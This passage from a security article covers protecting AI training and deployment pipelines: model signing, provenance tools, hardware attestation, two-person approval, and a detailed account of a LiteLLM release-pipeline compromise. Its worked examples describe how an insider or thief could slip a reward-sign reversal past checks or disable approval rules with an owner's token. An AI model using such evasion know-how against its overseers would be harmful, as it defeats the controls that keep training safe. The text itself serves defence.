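| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 2.2 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2 minutes 48 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

Signing itself took about half a second in every case, and the rest of the time was spent hashing. The time jumps between the second and third rows because the larger models don't fit in the machine's memory, so it has to read them from disk at a little over 1 GB per second. Half an hour is little compared with the months it takes to train a large model, but it's more of a problem for a server that has to restart quickly after a fault, though a server that loads only one copy of the weights has less to hash than the full folder.

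Few publishers have signed their models so far. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing feature. They also stress that a signature does not show what a model does or how its publisher made it.

### Recording how a model came about

Three research projects try to go further, either by recording a model's history or by checking its files more often.

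Atlas, from Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs, is the most complete. At each stage from data preparation to deployment, it hashes all inputs and outputs and records the settings and operations used. Each signed record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so someone with a fine-tuned model can trace it back to the base model and the data, much as Git's hashes lead back through earlier commits. Atlas also runs the work in a protected area of the processor, so the company renting out the machines can't easily tamper with it.

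In its developers' tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time on two fine-tuning jobs, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results. The developers call these results preliminary, and both models were small. They leave training across several protected machines to future work, so the figure is weak evidence of the overhead on a run with thousands of GPUs.

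An insider could alter a model's files after the laboratory has verified them, so *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks the hashes each time a model or dataset loads onto a GPU. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. In tests on five models, this was 11 to 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on the CPU.

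The top figure somewhat overstates Sentry's advantage because it comes from SHA-3, which was slow on the main processor. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the gain on the same GPU was at most 30-fold. The baseline program also hashed each file sequentially. Meiklejohn and colleagues' parallel method hashed about 28 GB per second when a model fitted in memory. At that speed, the largest model in Sentry's tests, at 8.6 GB, would take about a third of a second. Sentry's more durable advantage is that it can check data that goes straight from storage to the GPU, which a check on the main processor would miss.

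Training data needs a different method, because training programs shuffle it. Sentry hashes each example and adds up the hashes, so the order doesn't affect the result. At a typical setting, checking the data took 13% of the loading time for a set of images and 5% for a set of texts. However, the sum is complete only after the program has read the whole dataset. If someone has altered an example, the laboratory finds out after the model has trained on it and has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

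*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that models, datasets and packages must pass before entering a trusted environment. The gate would check security scan results and signed claims about the data, code, packages, settings and hardware behind a model. Sentry, by contrast, doesn't record how a model was trained.

The gate has three possible decisions: allow, quarantine and block. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, and the team can then convert the file to a safer format or ask the publisher for a signature. That seems more practical than blocking it, since most public models are unsigned and engineers would soon look for a way around a gate that blocked them all.

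The proposal is still a design. Tan and colleagues plan to test it on a copy of the 2022 PyTorch attack, malicious models from Hugging Face and models with backdoors, but have published no measurements.

| System | What it records or checks | Tested on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signing | Hash of each file, and who signed | Nine open models, up to 2,276 GB | About half a second, plus hashing |
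| Atlas | Inputs, outputs, settings and environment of each stage | Two small fine-tuning jobs | Under 8% of training time |
| Sentry | Hashes of models and data as they load | Five models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, and two datasets | 5–13% of data-loading time |
| *Attesting LLM Pipelines* | Signed claims about training and release | Nothing yet | None reported |

### What a chip can confirm about a running server

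An admission gate runs on the cluster's own software, and an attacker who controls that software can switch the gate off. Hardware attestation moves part of the check into the processor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, can run a virtual machine in encrypted memory and sign a statement about what it loaded. The laboratory could use this to protect its model server:

1. As the virtual machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it. The processor keeps a running value R and updates it with every piece: new R = H(old R, H(next piece)), where H is a hash function.
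2. A separate key server sends the machine a random number.
3. The processor signs R and the random number with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares R with the value it expects from the approved firmware, operating system and container. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the model's weights.

Software can add to R but can't set it to a value of its choice. If an attacker loads a modified container, R ends up with the wrong value, and loading the approved container afterwards won't correct it. The random number prevents the attacker from reusing an earlier genuine response.

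A matching R shows that a genuine processor loaded exactly the expected software, in the expected order. It doesn't show that the software is any good, or that it's still behaving as it did at the start. If a user exploits a flaw in the model server to take control of it, R stays the same. R also covers only what the machine was set up to measure. Many systems measure the firmware and operating system but not the container, which holds the laboratory's own code.

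GPUs need their own check. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support this kind of protection. A GPU's signed report identifies the card and its firmware, and shows whether protection is on. It doesn't identify the model or the calculations it runs, so the laboratory has to combine it with the main processor's report. Software on the main processor should verify the GPU before sending it any weights.

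Spoczynski and colleagues cite tests in which Intel's protection slowed models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%. With this protection, the laboratory doesn't have to trust the cloud company's staff as much, but it does have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. Atlas is not designed to defend against physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

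The same idea can protect build machines. SLSA is drafting build environment levels under which a build platform would compare each machine's state at start-up with known good values. This check could expose some implants like the one used against SolarWinds, which the current build levels leave to the platform's operators to handle.

### Why a training record is hard to check

Meiklejohn and colleagues treat training as a software build whose output is the weights. But hardly anyone can afford to train a large model again just to check the weights, and the two sets would match only if the training was deterministic.

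Researchers have looked for proofs that require less computation. In one proposal that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, the developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training and the entire training dataset, which few companies would agree to share. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, but so far none has worked on large models with a reasonable amount of computation.

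A laboratory that trained deterministically and kept its checkpoints has a simpler way to check its own run. It can repeat a stretch between two checkpoints with the approved code and see whether it gets the same weights. Such spot checks work well when the wrong code ran throughout, but can easily miss a brief change. Suppose a run has 1,000 such stretches. If the plus sign was active throughout, repeating any one of them would reveal it, using 0.1% of the original compute. If someone switched it on for only ten stretches, repeating ten at random would have about a 10% chance of including one of those. A 95% chance would take about 260 repeats, or about a quarter of the original compute.

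### Settings and prompts that load later

Developers often move numbers out of the code so that they can change them without a new build. The laboratory's reward line might become:

`reward = quality - harm_weight * harm`

The job then receives `harm_weight` when it starts. If Alice starts the approved container with `harm_weight=-0.5`, the two minus signs cancel and the detailed, harmful answer earns 1.15 again. The container's hash and attestation are still correct, and so is the processor's measurement, unless the laboratory has arranged for it to include the job's settings.

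The gate should therefore compare the whole job request, including command-line options and environment variables, with a settings file that two people have approved. The training code can also refuse to run if `harm_weight` is below zero.

System prompts are harder to verify because a company may keep them in a database so that staff can correct problems within minutes. A server that matches the approved version when measured at start-up can still load a different prompt an hour later. To catch an edit like those at xAI, the server could hash every new prompt before using it and check the hash against a signed list of approved prompts. If the hash isn't on the list, the server should keep using the old prompt and alert someone. A second person would then have to sign even urgent corrections, including those made at night.

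## How the checks work together, and how they fail together

Suppose Alice changes the minus sign to a plus by mistake and proposes the edit in the usual way. The invented laboratory runs every check on it:

| Check | What it receives | What it reports | Does it stop the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The commit with the plus sign | Nobody has altered the commit since Alice made it | No |
| Signature | Alice's signature and public key | Alice signed the commit | No |
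| Second approval | A diff of one line | Bob's approval or objection | Only if Bob notices |
| Sandbox | The proposed code and some sample answers | No unexpected files, programs or connections | No |
| Unit test | Two equally good answers, one of them harmful | The harmful answer earns more, 1.15 against 0.7 | Yes |
| Comparison of outputs | 1,000 sample answers | A list of pairs whose ranking has reversed | Yes, if somebody reads the list |
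| Short training run | A small model and the new reward code | More harmful answers than before | Yes, some hours later |
| Admission gate | The finished container and its attestations | The container comes from an approved commit | No |

Four of the eight checks let the plus sign through while working as designed. The laboratory still needs them because they tie the other results to the code that runs. Bob's approval and the unit test result each apply to one particular commit. The hash identifies that commit, and the gate rejects a container built from any other. Without these four checks, Alice could pass the test with one version of the line and train with another.

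If Alice wants to sabotage the chatbot, she knows that simply changing the sign to a plus would fail the unit test. She might instead reverse the sign only in jobs with more than 1,000 processors and hide that condition in a 2,000-line cleanup. A thief who has copied Alice's GitHub token probably knows less about the tests and may try the simple sign change.

| Check | What it receives and reports about Alice's sabotage | Stops it? | What it receives and reports about the thief's edit | Stops it? |
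|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Her commit, unaltered | No | The thief's commit, unaltered | No |
| Signature | A valid signature from Alice's key | No | A valid signature from GitHub's key, for Alice's account | Only if the branch requires Alice's own key |
| Second approval | A long tidy-up, which Bob may skim | Perhaps | One line, which Bob can ask Alice about | Probably |
| Sandbox | Code that does nothing unusual | No | Code that does nothing unusual | No |
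| Behaviour tests | Correct rewards, because the test job is small | No | A higher reward for the harmful answer | Yes |
| Static rule for reward code | A line that reads the number of processors | Yes | Nothing forbidden | No |
| Admission gate | A container from an approved commit | No | A container from an unapproved branch, if the thief skips the merge | Yes |
| Monitor on the real job | Wrong rewards for known answers | Yes, after training has begun | Wrong rewards for known answers | Yes, after training has begun |

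The thief does badly in the table because Alice is assumed to be an ordinary engineer. If she owns the laboratory's GitHub organisation, the thief can use her token to delete the approval rule and the required tests before proposing any change. An attacker did much the same to LiteLLM in October 2026.

### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process after the March attack by moving releases into a separate repository, switching to short-lived credentials for PyPI, locking their containers' version tags on Docker Hub and signing the containers, according to Park (2026) in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. LiteLLM said that on 21 October the project's own pipeline still "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

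*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's full account and corrects some of its early updates. It begins on 27 May, when somebody committed a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal installation of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Only revoking it could have made the leak harmless, because overwriting a commit doesn't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and GitHub may still serve the old commit to anyone who knows its hash.

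The agents needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. A separate account with permission to do that and little else would have been enough. Instead, the platform held a GitHub command-line token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to get into the platform and copied the token, which gave them control of every repository in the organisation. Two-factor login didn't help, because GitHub issues these tokens after the user has passed the second step and doesn't ask for it again before sensitive actions.

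Next the attacker added commits to branches of internal repositories, which made the build jobs there leak their secrets. These included tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights, so the attacker could now propose a change as one engineer and approve it as the other.

The attacker tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's source code from a repository they controlled. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, gives its name as `Berri-AI/litellm`, one hyphen away from the genuine `BerriAI/litellm`. Very few people could approve changes to the release repository, and the attacker couldn't get this one approved, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change directly.

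A LiteLLM release normally also needs an authorised engineer to start it and a special account to approve it. That account works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish releases and fixes more often. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens from enough people to do both.

Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate identities to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. If so, the relaxed rule made the attack harder to notice, but the attacker didn't need it.

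| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious containers appear |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops offering the version |
| 14:20 | The last malicious containers come down |

The containers stayed up nearly an hour longer than the package because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry.

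The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Park points out that this includes copies made by mirrors and build caches, so it isn't the number of infected machines. Like version 1.82.8 in March, the malware ran whenever Python started and collected cloud credentials and SSH keys. It also took the keys to customers' AI accounts. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models they could reach. As of that report on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

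### What each of LiteLLM's checks did

| Check | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule on the release repository | It blocked the change until the attacker used the owner's token | Held, then removed by the attacker |
| Approval from the office device | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week | Removed by LiteLLM |
| Approval by two engineers | The attacker used two stolen tokens | Met, with neither engineer involved |
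| Signature from the official pipeline | The pipeline signed what it had built | Genuine, on malicious code |
| Public source repository | Its tag for 1.107.0 contained no malware | Held, but the pipeline built from somewhere else |
| Customers' pinned versions and digests | They kept selecting older code | Held |
| Private registry for paying customers | The attacker's release did not reach it | Held |

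A customer who checked only the signature would have accepted the release. An origin check might not have helped either, because LiteLLM publishes from a separate repository, and a statement that the package came from that repository and its usual workflow would have been true. The gate also has to check that the source code came from the expected repository, matching the name exactly because a person could easily miss the extra hyphen.

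Comparing the package with the public source would have worked better, though it takes some preparation. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the published source archive with the project's Git history. Except for five edited files, the archive matched a later commit rather than its own version tag. Four of the edits also appear in LiteLLM's genuine releases. The fifth added one line, `data = "cook"`, which made the packaging tool include a folder that contained the malware and isn't in any public commit.

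If LiteLLM had required each package to match its tag, the check would have rejected genuine releases too, and somebody would soon have switched it off. For the check to work, the project would have to commit its routine edits before tagging a release. Any difference would then be a good reason to stop publication.

LiteLLM replaced its container-signing key on 23 October and moved to keyless signing in November. Both steps make sense after a theft on this scale, but neither would have stopped this release, because the attacker got the pipeline to use the signing key and didn't need to copy it.

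### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose the laboratory has three checks on a bad change, and they miss 20%, 30% and 40% of such changes. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases the attacker holds a credential that can switch off all three. Every bad change gets through in those cases, and 2.4% get through in the rest:

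0.05 + 0.95 × 0.024 = 0.0728, or about 7.3%.

The single credential accounts for more than two-thirds of the total, which changes what is worth fixing:

| What the laboratory does | Bad changes that get through |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3% |
| Adds a fourth check that misses half of bad changes, under the same credential | 6.1% |
| Makes all three original checks perfect | 5.0% |
| Halves the risk from the credential, to 2.5% | 4.8% |
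| Adds the fourth check where the credential can't reach it | 3.6% |
| Cuts the risk from the credential to 1% | 3.4% |

Halving the risk from the credential helps slightly more than making three mediocre checks perfect. The fourth check is no more reliable than a coin toss, but it helps about three times as much in the right place as in the wrong one.

Checks can also fail together without an attacker, because some bad changes are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose three checks catch every obvious bad change, which make up half the total, but miss 40%, 60% and 80% of the subtle ones. Overall, they miss 20%, 30% and 40% of bad changes. The chance that all three miss a bad change is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 9.6%, four times the 2.4% expected if their overall miss rates were independent. A laboratory can't detect this by measuring each check separately. It has to plant test changes, run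 each one through every check, and count how many get past them all.

The percentages are invented, and the 5% is the hardest to replace with a real number. Attackers look for the credential that switches everything off, so its theft isn't a random event. LiteLLM's attacker had the owner's token for 11 days before the release. A laboratory can at least list its powerful accounts and write down which checks each one can defeat:

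| Account or key | Approval rule | Required tests | Admission gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the GitHub organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the gate takes its policy from GitHub on trust |
| Administrator of the training cluster | No | No | Yes |
| Build system's signing key | No | No | Partly, by forging build attestations |

Any row with "yes" in every column is a shared failure waiting for a thief.

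### Taking the off switch away from one person

The laboratory should protect the gate's policy at least as carefully as its reward code. Keeping the policy in a protected repository helps, but the owner of the GitHub organisation can remove the protection. It is safer for two approvers to sign each version with their own keys, and for the gate to keep the matching public keys and reject any version without both signatures. The owner could then edit the file but couldn't make the cluster accept it. This is less convenient, because somebody has to collect signatures for every small correction, and an approver who leaves takes a key with them.

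Approvers also need to keep those keys on separate hardware. LiteLLM's rule of two engineers failed because both approvals depended on tokens that one attacker could collect. A hardware key that only protects the login doesn't solve this, because the login leaves behind a token that a thief can reuse. The device should sign the hash of the commit being approved and require a touch each time. Each approver then needs a spare, and can't approve anything without a device at hand. This causes delays, and LiteLLM relaxed its device rule during a busy week, when the rule might have been useful.

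No single person should be able to override the rules, either. Requiring two administrators for an override creates a different risk, which is that too few of them answer the phone. Suppose each is unreachable 30% of the time, and that each has the 2% yearly chance of compromise used in the earlier threshold calculation:

| Administrators | Fewer than two are reachable | An attacker controls at least two within a year |
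|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 0.23% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.57% |

Two administrators are too few, because the laboratory would be locked out in half of all emergencies. Six looks reasonable, especially if they live in different time zones. The figures again assume independence, so they are too optimistic if all six administrators keep their tokens in the same build system.

Code-hosting platforms limit how well a laboratory can protect these checks. On GitHub, any organisation owner can change the organisation's rules without anyone else's approval, and the laboratory can't operate without owners. It can reserve the role for separate accounts that nobody uses for daily work, and withhold it from coding agents and the platforms that run them. Even so, the final check before training should run where no GitHub account can reach it.

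### Changes that can't wait

Some changes are urgent. If at 3 a.m. the model server starts giving users instructions for making a poison, the engineer on call shouldn't have to wait for a second approval before acting.

Most emergencies call for stopping something, which is much less dangerous than running new code. One person could therefore be allowed to pause a training job, take a server offline, freeze a package or restore the previous approved container. An attacker with that power could at worst cause an outage or bring back an old bug, as long as the list of containers they can restore is short and excludes any with known security holes. Running any other code would still require a second person's approval. This way, LiteLLM could have let several people in different time zones take down its containers without letting any of them publish a new one.

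Occasionally a problem can be fixed only with new code, and the second approver is unreachable. Google's engineers call an override for such cases "breakglass". The company's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) recommends having one and making every use trigger an alarm and a prompt audit.

At the laboratory, an override for a system prompt might work like this:

1. The engineer on call writes the reason and names the exact hash of the new prompt.
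2. The server accepts that hash for 12 hours, and nothing else changes.
3. The system alerts the safety team at once and adds an entry to a log that administrators can't edit.
4. A second person reviews the prompt the next morning and either approves it or removes it.
5. If nobody does, the server goes back to the last approved prompt when the time runs out.

The expiry matters because temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. Relaxed rules should expire too. If LiteLLM's developers needed faster releases for a week, they could have set the device rule to return automatically on Friday. Reward code should have no override at all, because pausing a training job until morning only leaves some processors idle, whereas a bad night of training can force the laboratory to discard every step since the last checkpoint.

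A log only helps if someone sees it in time. According to Park, Upwind, an outside security company, was the first to report the malicious release. At the laboratory, switching off a branch rule should alert several people on a channel that the GitHub owner doesn't control, and should block releases until one of them confirms that the change was intended. This will cause some false alarms, but the number should be tolerable because legitimate rule changes should be rare.

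### Matching the checks to the file

Lighter review for documentation and scripts can be one tier of a wider scheme, which sorts files by how much damage a bad edit could do:

| Files | Before a change takes effect | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and throwaway scripts | Automated tests and an AI review | Minutes |
| Ordinary product code | The same, plus one human approval | Hours |
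| Reward code, data filters, evaluation code and system prompts | Two human approvals and a comparison of outputs, with a short training run where the change affects training | A day |
| Approval rules, required tests, gate policy and release workflows | Two approvals signed on hardware, by people who don't edit the files that the rules protect | A day or more |

Suppose the laboratory gets 1,000 proposals a week, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Two human approvals for every proposal would take 667 hours a week. If the 500 proposals in the top row need no human reviewer, the 460 for ordinary code need one, and the 40 dangerous ones in the bottom two rows need two, the total falls to 180 hours.

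The attack on LiteLLM shows why the bottom row has stricter rules than the reward code. The attacker edited the release workflow, which many teams would class as routine infrastructure, and left the project's main code unchanged.

Sorting by folder can miss changes to code that the reward depends on. If the reward line calls a function named `combine` from a shared maths library, somebody could reverse the reward's sign by editing that function, without opening the reward folder. The build system can deal with this by recording every file that the reward program loads during its tests and applying the strict rules to all of them, but a popular library then becomes slow to change for everyone. It is usually easier to copy the two or three functions that the reward code needs into its own folder.

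### What AI developers and standards bodies have published

Official guidance supports most of these rules in general terms. NIST, the US standards agency, lists "dual authorization" as an optional control in its main security catalogue, SP 800-53. This control requires two qualified people to carry out changes that the organisation selects. NIST also suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder, and warns organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety needs an immediate response.

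NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development for generative AI, SP 800-218A, is closer to the running example. It recommends that protected code storage cover training pipelines and reward models as well as weights. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, and they decide how many people must approve an edit to the reward line.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, defines five levels of security against theft, from one that should stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable states. Many of its recommendations, such as limiting who can reach the weights and preparing for insiders, would also make tampering harder. But a laboratory could protect its weights well against theft and still let any employee change its reward code, for example by reversing a sign.

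AI companies have described some of their own practices, usually in a sentence or two. In 2023, Anthropic recommended that developers use two-party control across the systems that develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and said it was introducing such controls itself. When it activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it said its more than 100 security controls included two-party authorisation for access to model weights and "enhanced change management protocols". Anthropic's statement about weights is clear. The change management protocols could cover reward code, but Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement what they require.

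OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes restricted access to the company's build pipelines and a requirement that several parties approve a merge into the branch from which the company deploys infrastructure. The post doesn't specify who can override the requirement or whether it applies to experimental changes to a reward function.

Google has published the most detail about enforcement. Its Binary Authorization for Borg can check that code went through review and came from a trusted build before Borg, the company's job scheduler, runs it. Teams set policies for their own services and can choose to record violations without blocking them. The published description therefore doesn't show how strictly Google applies the check to the code that trains Gemini.

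None of these company documents reports how many people can switch the checks off, how often anyone does, or how many planted bad changes get through. Those figures would replace the invented 5% in the calculation above. A company could probably publish them as yearly totals without helping an attacker much, and an auditor could ask for them in confidence.
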